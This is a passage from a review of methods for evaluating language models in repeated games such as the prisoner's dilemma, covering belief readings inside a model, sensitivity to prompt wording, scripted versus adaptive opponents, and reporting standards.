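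The last part of the method examines activity inside the model, which processes text through 48 layers before producing each word. A technique called the Jacobian lens estimates which words the activity in a given layer is making more likely. The researchers recorded the top 20 words at each point in the reasoning and grouped the most frequent into seven families, such as words about punishment and words about exploitation.

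### What the model identified and what it played

In the study's example game against ALLC, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Under the usual payoffs, it earned 136 of a possible 150 points, and ALLC earned 21.

The model could not have known in round eight that defecting was safe, because seven rounds of mutual cooperation fit TFT and GRIM as well as ALLC. Defecting was still a reasonable gamble. With the stated 70% chance of another round, defecting from then on earns an expected 16.7 more points against ALLC and 7.3 against TFT or GRIM, while steady cooperation earns 10 against any of them. If the three are equally likely, defecting earns 10.4 on average.

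The table gives averages over all 250 games, in percent. "Identified" is how often the model's top answer was the true script, and "best move" is the probability it gave to the best move.

| Script | Identified before reasoning | Identified after reasoning | Best move before reasoning | Best move after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 1.7 | 87.8 | 27.1 | 83.3 |
| ALLD | 90.6 | 96.0 | 34.2 | 93.6 |
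| RANDOM | 0.0 | 26.1 | 32.0 | 86.8 |
| GRIM | 9.7 | 20.7 | 40.7 | 87.9 |
| TFT | 49.3 | 51.4 | 71.3 | 35.2 |

The researchers conclude that reasoning generally helps, except against TFT. The table also fits a simpler explanation, that reasoning makes the model more likely to defect against any partner. Before reasoning, the model gave defection a probability of 27 to 34% against ALLC, ALLD, RANDOM and TFT. After reasoning, the probability was 65% against TFT and 83 to 94% against the other three. Defection is the best response to those three but not to TFT, so a general shift toward defecting looks like better play everywhere except against TFT.

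The early lean toward cooperation may come partly from the names of the moves. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that two larger models from the Qwen2.5 family, on which this model is based, always cooperated when asked directly to play a named prisoner's dilemma. No model cooperated consistently in games with neutral labels.

Against RANDOM, the model picked the right script 26% of the time, barely above the 20% expected from guessing among five options, yet it gave the best move a probability of 87%. Choosing good moves is therefore poor evidence that a subject has understood its partner.

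Scoring each round separately causes a different problem with GRIM. A subject that defects in all 30 rounds makes one wrong move, the first defection, and then the best move 29 times, but it earns 34 points when steady cooperation would have earned 90. The model's 88% against GRIM includes many rounds in which it responded correctly to retaliation it had provoked.

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of move. The belief reading reached its final value after a median of 29% of the reasoning against ALLD, 40% against ALLC, 67% against RANDOM, 82% against GRIM and 88% against TFT. The move settled at about 98% against every script. Changes in belief also predicted later changes in the move better than changes in the move predicted later changes in belief.

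This is good evidence that the model's stated view of its partner helps determine its move, but it does not show that the move was undecided until the end. Bogdan and colleagues point out that forcing an early answer leaves out steps the model was always going to take. If the model almost always ends by calculating payoffs, and that calculation almost always favors defection, the outcome may be predictable long before a forced answer reveals it.

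### How tit-for-tat comes to look like constant defection

The model's play got worse with reasoning only against TFT. In 94.6% of the TFT rounds where the model ended on the wrong script, it had identified TFT at some earlier point. In round 10 of one game, the probability of TFT was close to 100% from about sentence 50 to sentence 67. The model then reread one of its own earlier defections, and by sentence 75 the probability of TFT had fallen to almost zero and the probability of defecting was rising.

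The 94.6% figure is less bad than it sounds, because a model that kept changing its answer would probably name TFT at some point in most rounds. The model answered the question dozens of times in a long round, and TFT was already its top answer in about half of TFT rounds before any reasoning. It would help to know how often the model named TFT against ALLD, where TFT is the wrong answer.

The trend is clearer over the three ten-round parts of a game, where the average probability the model gave to TFT fell from 0.56 to 0.48 to 0.43, while the probability of defecting rose from 0.55 to 0.73. As mutual defections accumulated, the model increasingly mistook TFT for ALLD.

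The model's own moves created much of this misleading evidence. When it defected, TFT copied it, and the next prompt showed one more defection by the partner. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the visible history contained only defections, which TFT, GRIM and ALLD would all have produced. The prompt included past moves but not past reasoning, so a model that had correctly identified TFT in round 5 had no record of that in round 20.

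A subject in that position can't tell which script it faces, but it can test for TFT by cooperating once. Against ALLD or GRIM, this loses 1 point. Against TFT, it restores cooperation and earns about 3.7 points more than defecting for good, at the stated 70% continuation probability. The test is worthwhile whenever the subject thinks TFT is more than about 21% likely, so a subject that considers the three scripts equally likely should try it. Judging ALLD the most likely script is excusable here, but treating it as certain is a worse mistake because the subject would then never run the test.

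People seem to learn in the opposite direction. David Gill and colleagues asked people playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma what strategies they thought others were using. These beliefs strongly predicted cooperation and became more accurate with experience. However, people could learn across a series of games, whereas the model began each game afresh.

### The same defection from different causes

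The belief readings suggest that the model's defections against ALLC, RANDOM and TFT often had different causes. A test that records only moves would count them as the same behavior.

Against ALLC, the model usually defected after identifying that its partner never retaliates, which counts as exploitation here. Against RANDOM, it seldom identified the script, and defection was a cautious choice. A subject that considered all five scripts equally likely at the start could expect 8.9 points from always defecting and 7 from always cooperating. Against TFT, the model often defected because it had misidentified its partner, which would have rewarded cooperation.

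Misidentification can't explain all of the defections against TFT, however. The model identified TFT in 51.4% of rounds and gave cooperation an average probability of 35.2%. Even if it had always defected when it misidentified TFT, its average probability of cooperating when it identified TFT correctly would have been at most 68%, which leaves at least about a third for defection. Some of that defection may have done little harm, because defecting loses little when TFT is about to cooperate.

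The words from the middle layers do not separate the causes well. Words like "exploit" appeared in 22.7% of reasoning segments against ALLC, 25.4% against RANDOM and 13.9% against ALLD. Against ALLC, they could reflect a plan to take advantage of the partner. In round 17 of a game against TFT, the written reasoning included the concern that the opponent was "trying to exploit my behavior", and the lens had picked up such words 605 tokens before one first appeared in the reasoning. A count of these words therefore mixes the fear of being exploited with the intention to exploit. The researchers did not test whether removing these concepts changed the moves, so the results show only that the words accompany the decision.

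Telling the model its partner's rule is a more direct test. If the model stops defecting when told that its partner plays TFT, misidentification was probably the cause. If it keeps defecting against a partner it knows always cooperates, it isn't defecting out of ignorance. Another approach is to have the language model only label the opponent's strategy while a separate program works out the reply, as *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) describes. This makes it much easier to trace wrong moves to wrong labels.

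### How far to trust the belief readings

The belief question listed five scripts, always including the true one, so it may have suggested the answer. A model that had never considered an unconditional cooperator could choose that option after seeing it listed. The options were also labeled with letters, and Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) found in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* that Llama 3.1 70B favored the action labeled A, even when its own estimate of the opponent made B the better choice.

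The readings may also follow the wording of the reasoning too closely. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) found that a model given a finished piece of reasoning tends to take the answer stated in it without reworking the steps. If the reasoning has just included the statement that the opponent always cooperates, a high probability for ALLC may only repeat that statement.

A model can also infer more about its opponent than its answers show. Sobotka and colleagues had three open-weight models play opponents that chose each move with a fixed probability. Simple classifiers trained on the models' internal activity estimated those probabilities more accurately than the models did when asked. The 26% for RANDOM might therefore understate what the model could detect.

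The scoring treats one script as correct even when the ten visible rounds are consistent with several. A fairer standard would compare the model's probabilities with those of an ideal observer who saw the same ten rounds. After ten mutual defections, for example, that observer would not be certain that the opponent was playing tit-for-tat either.

All of these results come from one small model, and larger models differ in some respects. Playing the best response to their own internal estimates would have raised the expected payoff of the three open-weight models that Sobotka and colleagues studied in about 95% of games. Playing the best response to its stated belief would have raised GPT-5.4 mini's expected payoff in only 8.5% of games with two moves, but in 28.1% of games with three.

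Working out what the opponent is doing still seems harder than acting on that information. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, had GPT-5.4 play hide-and-seek, in which one player scores when the two choices match and the other scores when they differ. Some of the scripts kept a running estimate of GPT-5.4's next move, so the researchers knew the correct answer at every point. In a small test with 54 decisions per condition, GPT-5.4 chose the best move 66.7% of the time from the history alone and 96.3% when the researchers supplied the script's estimate. In a separate test, GPT-5.4 had to infer the estimate itself, and its average squared error was 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have had by always answering one half.

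## How prompts, memory and payoffs change the results

Most scores against scripted opponents come from one version of the prompt, so they reflect the wording as well as the model. In earlier checks, rewording the prompt hardly changed how GPT-4 treated a partner that defected once, but Llama 2's play against ALLD depended on how many past rounds it could see. Two 2026 audits measured such effects across several models.

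### The design of the two audits

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, published in May, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) varied the prompt in a ten-round prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs. The same team published a longer analysis in October, *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*. The two papers also share models and most of their design, so the second is not an independent check on the first.

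The subjects were GPT-5.2, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, all of which now have successors. Each played TFT, RANDOM, ALLC, ALLD and a copy of itself with the same prompt. The researchers ran 30 games of every version.

Every prompt included a persona, a short description of the character the model should play. This one was a strategic participant who maximises long-term payoff, studies the opponent for exploitable patterns and adjusts to gain an advantage. The researchers then varied one part of the prompt at a time:

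- They wrote the persona as a paragraph, a bullet list or a two-column table.
- They described the game in standard terms, in moral terms ("cooperate fairly" or "exploit") or in terms of risk.
- They gave the history of play as a table or in sentences, with or without summary statistics such as each player's cooperation rate.

### One persona in three layouts

The clearest result for a single script is in the May paper, where GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more against ALLC with the table persona than with the paragraph one. That is the largest difference possible against ALLC, so GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table and cooperated in every round with the paragraph. With the bullet list, it earned 1.46 points a round less than with the table, so it cooperated about 73% of the time.

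GPT-5.2 never exploited an unconditional cooperator when given the paragraph but always did when given the table, so a tester who used only one of them would have reported a misleading result.

The three personas also differ slightly in wording. In the paragraph, "staying competitive" qualifies the search for an advantage, while in the list and the table it is a separate item. But the list and the table share almost all their words, and two copies of GPT-5.2 cooperated in 23% of rounds with the list and 97% with the table, so layout itself must affect cooperation.

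Neither audit tested a prompt without a persona. An instruction to maximise long-term payoff and look for exploitable patterns can justify either cooperating or defecting, and layout may have more influence when the instructions support both choices. The effects might be smaller in a test that only states the rules.

### The size of each effect

The table shows how many percentage points the cooperation rate changed with each change of wording. In each cell, the first number is for games against scripts and the second is for games between two copies of the model. The script figures give the average size of the change across the four scripts, whether cooperation rose or fell.

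| Change in the prompt | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona: paragraph to list | 27.1, 75.2 | 31.5, 77.7 | 7.0, 35.7 | 10.1, 1.3 |
| Persona: paragraph to table | 58.9, 1.2 | 42.9, 14.3 | 7.4, 36.0 | 5.5, 7.7 |
| Game: standard to moral | 11.7, 19.3 | 5.8, 0.8 | 2.5, 9.0 | 1.6, 2.2 |
| Game: standard to risk | 12.7, 4.7 | 8.6, 3.3 | 2.4, 7.5 | 7.2, 6.7 |
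| History: table to sentences with statistics | 3.0, 4.3 | 8.9, 2.5 | 1.8, 13.8 | 1.2, 0.5 |

The persona mattered most for every model except DeepSeek V3.2, and the format of the history usually mattered least. Results from one model would have been a poor guide to the others. For example, against scripted opponents, presenting the history as a table instead of a paragraph changed GPT-5.2's results by 59 points and DeepSeek's by fewer than 6.

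The averages hide differences between scripts. Ye and colleagues report that GPT-5.2 was least cooperative with the table persona against all four scripts, but they give most of the results for individual scripts only in charts. If the October games matched the May ones, the 100-point change against ALLC implies an average change of about 45 points against the other three scripts.

The risk version also wrongly describes cooperating as "safer but vulnerable" and defecting as "riskier". In a single round, defecting is safer, because a defector earns at least 1 point and a cooperator may earn nothing. A model that changed its play after reading this version might have been following the description rather than the payoffs.

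### Correcting for many comparisons

With enough comparisons, some will look significant by chance. The May paper gives uncorrected p-values. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* applied the Holm correction, which multiplies the smallest p-value in a group by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. The large persona effects between copies were still clearly significant after the correction.

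The correction works within each group, and the prisoner's dilemma results contain 24 groups (four models, three kinds of change and two outcomes). Even if no wording had any effect, about one group would still be expected to produce a false positive. DeepSeek's 1.3-point change, which was significant at the 5% level, is therefore weak evidence of an effect.

Statistical significance is also a poor guide to effect size here. In games between copies of the same model, changing the history format shifted Gemini 2.5 Flash's results by 13.8 points and GPT-5.2's by up to 6.2, but only the GPT-5.2 result was significant. Gemini's games probably varied more, and 30 games were too few to tell whether its shift was real.

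The researchers didn't test one large difference because it lies between the baselines of two experiments. In the persona experiment, copies of GPT-5.2 with the paragraph persona cooperated in 98.2% of rounds. The experiment on game descriptions used the same persona, and there the moral wording raised cooperation by 19.3 points, so cooperation with the standard wording was at most 80.7%. Cooperation therefore differed by at least 17 points between two versions that both look like the ordinary prompt, almost as much as the effect of the moral wording. Judging by the printed prompts, the cause may be that the researchers told the model to maximise its total points in the standard game description, but asked for "a reasonable action" in their general template.

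### Scripts compared with copies

The October paper compares twelve pairs of wordings for each of the four models. The effect of wording was larger between copies in 9 of these 48 comparisons and larger against scripts in 15, with no detectable difference in the other 24. Haiku 4.5 accounts for ten of the 15. The paper emphasises that wording effects can grow when two models play each other, but this is not the general pattern, although it holds for the change from paragraph to list in three of the four models. The intervals are not corrected for multiple comparisons, so two or three of the 24 detected differences could be chance.

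These comparisons changed the prompt as well as the partner. In games against scripts, the researchers told the model that its opponent followed a fixed but undisclosed policy. In games between copies, they told it that the other agent was "another model-driven player with the same prompt framing".

GPT-5.2's first moves suggest that this description of the partner matters. With the table persona, it defected in every round against ALLC, including the first. Copies with the same persona playing each other defected in only 3% of rounds, or 0.3 times a game each, so at most 30% of them opened with D. The partner's behavior can't explain this difference, because the partner has not yet acted in round one. If the May and October prompts were otherwise the same, the description must have caused it. As with last-round cooperation, the model may have expected a partner like itself to make the same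 choice.

A tester who wants to isolate the effect of interaction should therefore describe the partner in the same words in both settings.

### Counting unreadable answers as defections

In both audits, the researchers counted an answer that was still unreadable after one retry as a defection. The direct effect on scores is small. For example, a model that always forgives but whose answers stay unreadable 5% of the time would score 95% for forgiveness and 5% for retaliation.

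The indirect effect can be much larger because a reactive script responds to the recorded move. Suppose a subject plays TFT for ten rounds and its answer in round four is unreadable. If all its answers were readable, it would cooperate in all ten rounds and earn 30 points against any of these scripts.

| Script | Points with one unreadable answer | Rounds recorded as cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 32 | 9 |
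| TFT | 29 | 6 |
| GRIM | 19 | 4 |

Against TFT, the false defection recorded for the unreadable answer starts a cycle of retaliation that lasts until the end of the game. The subject appears to have answered each of the script's three defections with a defection, but none of these would have happened without the unreadable answer. The total of 29 points doesn't reveal the problem. The false defection also appears in the history shown to the model, which may continue the pattern.

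Even a failure rate of 0.9% per move would produce at least one false defection in about 9% of ten-round games. The researchers recorded whether each answer was readable, so they could calculate the actual rate, but neither audit includes it.

### Changing the payoffs or the names

A model may play the prisoner's dilemma well because it has worked out the incentives or because its training data contained many discussions of the game. *Evaluating Counterfactual Strategic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Georgousis, Lymperaiou and colleagues, March 2026) tried to separate these explanations. It tested six models from 2024 and 2025, usually with five games of 16 rounds per pairing.

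The study borrowed from another game, the Stag Hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or each catch a hare alone. With the study's payoffs, each earns 6 if both hunt stag and 2 if both hunt hare. If they choose differently, the hare hunter earns 4 and the stag hunter 1. Hunting stag is the better choice whenever the partner is more than one-third likely to do the same. In the study's prisoner's dilemma (T = 6, R = 4, P = 2, S = 1), by contrast, defecting earns more in a single round whatever the partner does.

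Researchers could change the names and the payoffs separately to test which of them a model relies on. If it relies on familiar names, its play should change when C and D are renamed stag and hare with the same payoffs. A model that works from the payoffs should instead change its play when C and D keep their names but the payoffs become those of a Stag Hunt.

Renaming the moves made little difference to the stronger models, but Mistral Large became less consistent and slower to adapt. Changing the payoffs to those of a Stag Hunt produced larger differences. Many models moved toward cooperation, often after some delay, while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek R1 frequently stayed with the safer option. The test does not fully rule out recall, since the Stag Hunt is also a textbook game. Neutral names with unfamiliar payoffs would be a harder test.

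One of the study's scripts is called "TFT" (tit-for-tat), but it plays the best reply to the subject's last move. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, the best reply is always D, so the script defects every round once it begins replying. With Stag Hunt payoffs, the best reply is to copy the subject, so the script plays true tit-for-tat. Changing the payoffs therefore also changed the partner's behavior. The script that replies to the subject's most frequent move has the same problem. The other two always defect or follow a fixed cycle, so defecting is the best response to all four scripts in the prisoner's dilemma. Low cooperation there cannot show whether a model would reciprocate.

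The prompt still affects scores against scripted opponents. Against the constant defector, Mistral Large averaged 29.8 points when told to reason step by step and 18.6 when told to consult several imagined experts. Every complete game against that script should score between 16 and 32. Scores in that range that average 18.6 can't have a standard deviation much above 6, yet the paper reports 10.6. Some games were probably cut short or included unreadable answers that earned nothing. Mistral's answers were valid 99.4% of the time overall, but a few failures concentrated in the same games could explain the difference.

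### A reminder about the total score

In *SODE* (May 2026), Jung, Oh and colleagues tested five small open-weight models against four scripts, some extortionate and some generous, that Hilbe and his co-authors had used with students. Each model played 50 games of 30 rounds against each script. The researchers measured how much more often a model cooperated with the generous scripts than with the extortionate ones.

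The gap was 53 percentage points for Qwen3-8B, 33 for a small DeepSeek-R1 model and 2 for Olmo-3-7B-Think, all of which reason before answering. The students in Hilbe's study had a gap of about 34 points. Two models from Meta and Google that don't reason before answering showed almost no gap on average.

Qwen's written reasoning included the calculation showing that defection is the best response to RANDOM. That calculation leaves out how a move affects what a reactive script does next.

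Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the strategy with the highest immediate payoff "may not necessarily lead to the highest total score over the entire game". With the reminder, Qwen's gap rose from 53 to 80 points. A Meta model that does not reason before answering did not improve.

According to the introduction, the reminder improved several reasoning models, but the figures for these games come from Qwen alone. One table compares Qwen's 80 with the three-model average of 29, which makes the improvement look almost twice as large as it was.

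A wider gap also doesn't necessarily mean better play, because steady cooperation earns more than steady defection against the extortionate scripts too. With the reminder, Qwen kept cooperating with the generous scripts, but its cooperation with the extortionate ones still collapsed quickly. A model maximising its total score should have tried harder to cooperate with both.

Like the hint about mistakes given to GPT-4, the reminder may have worked as a suggestion to cooperate. Testers could check this by including the reminder in games against RANDOM, where cooperating lowers the agent's total payoff.

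### What a report of a test should state

Ye and colleagues propose an "audit card" on which researchers state, before they see the results, their claim, the versions they will try and how much change would overturn the claim. Afterwards they label the claim robust, limited to certain conditions, dependent on implementation or inconclusive. The audits show why it matters to choose the versions and the threshold in advance. The claim that GPT-5.2 cooperates stably with a copy of itself failed when the persona layout changed, but because the researchers had set no threshold, they could not decide whether the 6.2-point effect of the history format also counted against it.

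For a test with scripts, a report should include:

- The full prompt, including any persona and everything the model was told about its partner.
- Results for several wordings, script by script, with the lowest and highest beside the main figure. An average over scripts would have hidden GPT-5.2's switch from never exploiting ALLC to always exploiting it.
- The number of games, the spread of scores, and how many comparisons the researchers made, including those they left out of the main text.
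- The share of unreadable answers for each model, split by the partner's previous move, and the scores without the affected games.
- The moves each script makes under every set of payoffs in the test.

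## Scripted opponents compared with partners that adapt

A script lets the tester control the opponent's behavior, but partners outside the laboratory may learn, negotiate or walk away. A score against a script is therefore most useful when it predicts how the subject would play against such partners. Several studies have measured how well these results carry over, many using trained agents instead of language models.

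Opponents adapt to different degrees, so there is no sharp line between scripted and adaptive ones. The Bayesian script in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments changes its play as it updates its estimate of the opponent, but its updating rule stays fixed. A language model's weights also stay fixed during a match, so it adapts only through the history in its prompt. An agent still in training can change its whole way of playing.

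### The case for a fixed partner

Scripted opponents stay usable longer than other partners. In the early 2000s, Darse Billings ran two competitions for programs that play rock-paper-scissors 1,000 times in a row. More than twenty years later, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues used 43 of those programs to test new learning agents in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), and anyone can still run the same test. If the partner is a language model, testers may be unable to repeat the test once the developer withdraws the model.

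Scores against other models also shift with the mix of models, as in Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments. In one of the games that Tewolde and colleagues used, Qwen3-30B ranked second of six models when all six were equally common, but second from last after a simulation in which higher-scoring models gradually became more common. Scores against a pool of scripts depend on the mix too, but other researchers can rebuild that pool exactly.

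A tester can also work out the best response to a script, but measures that rely on this can fail with other partners. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) put nine language models into stories where cooperating was the ethical choice. They scored each round's payoff by how close it came to the most the model could have earned, given the partner's move in that round. Defecting always earns the most in a single round, so this score is 100% minus the cooperation rate. In the paper's main table, the score and the cooperation rate add up to between 98 and 101% for every model.

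That is a fair measure against ALLC and ALLD, the study's two scripts, because neither responds to the subject. It would be badly misleading for a game between two models. In one story, two companies share the market equally if both respect their users' privacy, but new users fall to 60 a month if both violate it. If a normal month brings 100 new users, each company gets 50 when both cooperate and 30 when both defect, yet the measure would give the cooperators 0% and the defectors 100%.

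Finally, a fixed rule makes the subject's reactions easier to explain, because the tester can check the subject's guess about its partner against that rule, as in *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games*. When two models play each other, both may revise their guesses every round, and the tester has no correct answer to compare them with.

### What a script leaves out

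A script has nothing at stake, so ALLC keeps cooperating after a hundred defections, while a person or company would sooner or later retaliate or leave. A subject's exploitation of ALLC therefore shows what it does when its partner never responds, but its gain overstates what the same conduct would earn from most real partners. GRIM, which punishes defection, has the opposite limitation, because it never returns to cooperation, even when both players would gain from starting again.

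Scripted opponents also can't send messages unless the tester writes them in advance. In the experiment where people could chat with GPT-5.2, both players cooperated in most rounds. A script could send "let's both cooperate", but it could not answer an unexpected proposal.

Language models pose a further problem because they may have learned the famous scripts from their training text. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) describes tit-for-tat as heavily represented in training data. A model that plays well against tit-for-tat may be repeating published advice, and might do much worse against a rule that nobody has written about. Testers can check this by drawing a script's four cooperation probabilities at random. There is no literature on such a rule, but the tester can still compute the best response to it.

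### Whether scripts predict play between models

Backmann and colleagues allow a direct comparison of scripted and adaptive opponents, because some of their models played one another as well as the two scripts, in a story about environmentally safe production. In the prisoner's dilemma, DeepSeek-R1 defected consistently whatever its opponent did, so its play against the scripts would have been enough to predict its play with other models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed its partners most closely, particularly when they always defected.

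The researchers also estimated how much the partner mattered for each model. They trained a statistical model to predict cooperation from the game, the story, the threat of elimination and the choice of script, then scrambled one factor at a time and recorded how much worse the predictions became. The choice of script accounted for 37% of the combined effect for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 22% for DeepSeek-R1, 15% for GPT-4o and 9% for Llama 3.3 70B, though the Llama figure was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

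All of these models now have successors, but the procedure is still useful. A tester can use just two scripts to find which subjects respond to their partners at all, then pay for live partners to test those subjects.

### An agent tested with frozen partners and then with a learner

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2017), in *Maintaining cooperation in complex social dilemmas using deep reinforcement learning*, compared fixed partners with one that learned, using games where no single move is labelled as cooperation or defection. In one game, Coins, two players move around a five-by-five board where coins of two colours appear. A player earns 1 point for picking up any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses 2.

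The researchers first trained neural networks in pairs. Networks rewarded for their own points learned to take every coin, and networks rewarded for the pair's total learned to take only their own colour. The researchers then combined the two kinds into an agent called approximate Markov tit-for-tat, or amTFT, which works as follows:

1. It plays like the cooperative network and compares each of its partner's moves with the move that network would have made.
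2. When the partner's move differs, it simulates the rest of the game with and without the deviation to estimate how much the partner gained, and adds this to a running total.
3. If the total passes a threshold, it plays like the selfish network for long enough that the partner loses more than it gained.
4. It then returns to cooperating.

The test partners were the cooperative network, the selfish network and a copy of the agent. The networks count as scripts because they had stopped learning and followed fixed rules, although nobody could write those rules out. Each pair played 1,000 games, both in Coins and in a version of the video game Pong where scoring earns a player 1 point and takes 2 from the other player.

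The table gives three scores for each game. "Copy" is the agent's average points when it plays a copy of itself. "Safety" is its points against the selfish network, minus what another selfish network would have earned in its place. "Incentive" is how much more a partner earns against the agent by using the cooperative network than by using the selfish one.

| Agent | Coins: copy | Coins: safety | Coins: incentive | Pong: copy | Pong: safety | Pong: incentive |
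|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative network | 68 | −58 | −41 | −1 | −18 | −14 |
| Selfish network | 2 | 0 | −58 | −7 | 0 | −19 |
| amTFT | 63 | −16 | 33 | −2 | −1 | 2.5 |
| GRIM | 2 | 0 | −59 | −7 | 0 | −18 |

Only amTFT gave its partner a reason to cooperate. GRIM, which cooperates indefinitely with a copy of itself in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, did no better here than the selfish network. The version tested treats any departure from the cooperative network's move as defection, even though two cooperative players can easily take different routes to the same coin. amTFT reacts only when a move gains the partner points. A tester who uses a script in a more complex game must decide what counts as defection, and that choice can matter more than the script's rule.

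Lerer and Peysakhovich then reversed the roles in Coins by keeping the agent fixed and training a new network, rewarded only for its own points, as its partner. The new network learned to take every coin against both the cooperative and selfish networks, though it learned more slowly against the selfish network because that opponent reached the coins first. Against amTFT, it learned to cooperate, and both players earned more.

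The incentive scores had been consistent with this result, at 33 for amTFT, −41 for the cooperative network and −58 for the selfish one. In this game, comparing two fixed partners correctly predicted a learning partner's behavior. The evidence is limited to three agents in one game, because the learning algorithm was unstable when the researchers tried to repeat the experiment in Pong. A learner could also find a weakness that neither fixed partner exploited.

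### How much a fixed pool misses

The rock-paper-scissors study estimates the size of that risk. Players cannot cooperate in this game, since one side's win is the other's loss, but the opponents are as varied as any in this field. Some of the 43 programs always play rock or follow the digits of pi. The program that won the first competition predicts its opponent's next move in several ways and uses whichever has worked best so far.

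Lanctot and colleagues measured each program's exploitability in two ways. They recorded the most that any program in the pool won from it over 1,000 rounds, which averaged 316 points. They also trained eight learning agents against each program separately and recorded the most that any of them won, which averaged 420 points. Testing with the pool alone therefore found about three-quarters of the weakness that the trained agents found, and the trained agents may have missed some.

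Noise can instead make the pool's estimate of exploitability too high. Nobody can exploit a player that chooses truly at random, but the researchers' random player scored 9.3 because the estimate is the largest of 43 noisy averages. This error is tiny compared with 316, but it would matter when comparing two agents that both score around 10.

The study also tested whether skill against one set of scripts carries over to another. The table shows how many points one kind of learning agent won per 1,000 rounds. Random play earns about zero.

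| Trained against | Tested against | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Another learning agent | All 43 programs | 16 |
| All 43 programs | The same 43 programs | 220 |
| 33 of the programs | The other 10 | 120–130 |

The last row averages 50 different ways of choosing the ten. An agent that had trained against the programs it was tested on scored almost twice as much as one that had not. The second agent had still learned something general, since it earned far more than zero from unfamiliar programs. Training against another learner transferred worst, so a partner that adapts is not automatically better for training.

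The unfamiliar programs were also not entirely new, since all 43 programs came from the same pair of competitions and some authors built theirs around others in the pool. Programs from another source could be harder opponents.

Lanctot and colleagues got their best result from an agent that trained sometimes against the programs and sometimes against a second agent that was learning at the same time. The first agent won 258 points per match and had an exploitability of 11, close to the random player's 9.3. The researchers measured both figures with the programs it had trained on, so the 258 should be compared with the 220, and the agent would probably score lower against unfamiliar programs.

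### Training a language model against scripts

Researchers also use scripts to train language models to cooperate. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) fine-tuned Gemma2-2b, a small open-weight model from Google, on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The rewards drew on utilitarian ethics, which judges an act by its consequences, and deontological ethics, which judges it by whether it breaks a duty. The main training opponents were TFT and a second model that was also learning. An appendix covers RANDOM, ALLD and ALLC as opponents.

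TFT alone would be a poor test of what such a model has learned, because in a long game a model does best by cooperating with TFT whether it is rewarded only for its own points or for the total that both players earn. Against the unconditional scripts ALLC and ALLD, a model rewarded only for its own points should always defect, while one rewarded for the total should always cooperate. With the usual points, cooperating raises the total by 1 against ALLC and by 3 against ALLD.

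Tennant and colleagues report that some of the learned strategies carried over to other matrix games, meaning games whose payoffs fit in a table like the one for the prisoner's dilemma. Whether the strategies carry over to other kinds of partner is a separate question. *MoralReason* (2025) argues that the result is weak evidence of generalisation because the training and test games were so similar and the training was so long. *MoralReason* proposes a rival method, but the objection is reasonable.

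A later result suggests that the choice of training game matters greatly. In *Pedagogical Games*, a model fine-tuned only on numerical repeated public goods games took up to 35% fewer harmful actions in unrelated interactive environments. Training on pairwise reciprocity games, the family that includes the repeated prisoner's dilemma, did not produce this benefit, so a model that learns to reciprocate with one partner may have learned little that applies elsewhere. The benefit also depended on matching the complexity of the training games to the model's ability.

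### Cooperation when partners change

CoopEval, by Tewolde and colleagues, had six language models play four social dilemmas with one another, with no scripted opponents. All six models now have successors. The study scaled average payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates.

When each game was played once, the models scored 0.07. When the same players met repeatedly, with an 80% chance of another round and a prompt showing the last three rounds, they scored 0.59. When each player instead met a new partner every round and saw that partner's recent record, the score fell to 0.32. It was 0.23 when the prompt also described how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The difference between 0.32 and 0.23 is smaller than the uncertainty reported for either score, but the fall from 0.59 is large.

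Scripts could have shown part of this. The tester could keep the scripts' moves identical in two conditions and tell the subject in one of them that its partner changes every round. Any difference in play would then come from the subject alone. Scripts would be better for testing one of the study's findings, that models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record yet. In live games, those partners may also differ in other ways, but a tester can write two records that differ in only one move.

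Scripts would probably understate the total fall in cooperation, because when one live partner hesitates, the other becomes more likely to hesitate too. Suppose a subject cooperates in the first round and after 5% of its partner's defections. The table shows how often it cooperates if it also cooperates after 95% of its partner's cooperative moves, and if changing partners lowers that figure to 85%. At the study's 80% continuation probability, games last five rounds on average.

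| Partner | Five rounds, returns 95% | Five rounds, returns 85% | Long game, returns 95% | Long game, returns 85% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | 96% | 88% | 95% | 85% |
| TFT | 94% | 83% | 50% | 25% |
| A copy of the subject | 91% | 75% | 50% | 25% |

Over five rounds, the same change in the subject lowers its cooperation by 8 percentage points with ALLC, 11 with TFT and almost 16 with a copy of itself. Both scripts understate the drop seen in self-play, where two hesitant players make each other less cooperative. In a long game TFT reproduces the whole effect, so the usual short games make scripts look less realistic than they would in longer games. Another reason to avoid short games, from Fontana and colleagues, is that a model needs many rounds to work out its partner's pattern.

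Tit-for-tat can't be used unchanged when partners rotate, because a new partner has no earlier move by the subject to copy. The tester would need a script that copies what the subject did to its previous partner. Even then, the result would depend on the rule the tester chose. To learn how six particular models affect one another, a researcher has to have them play together.

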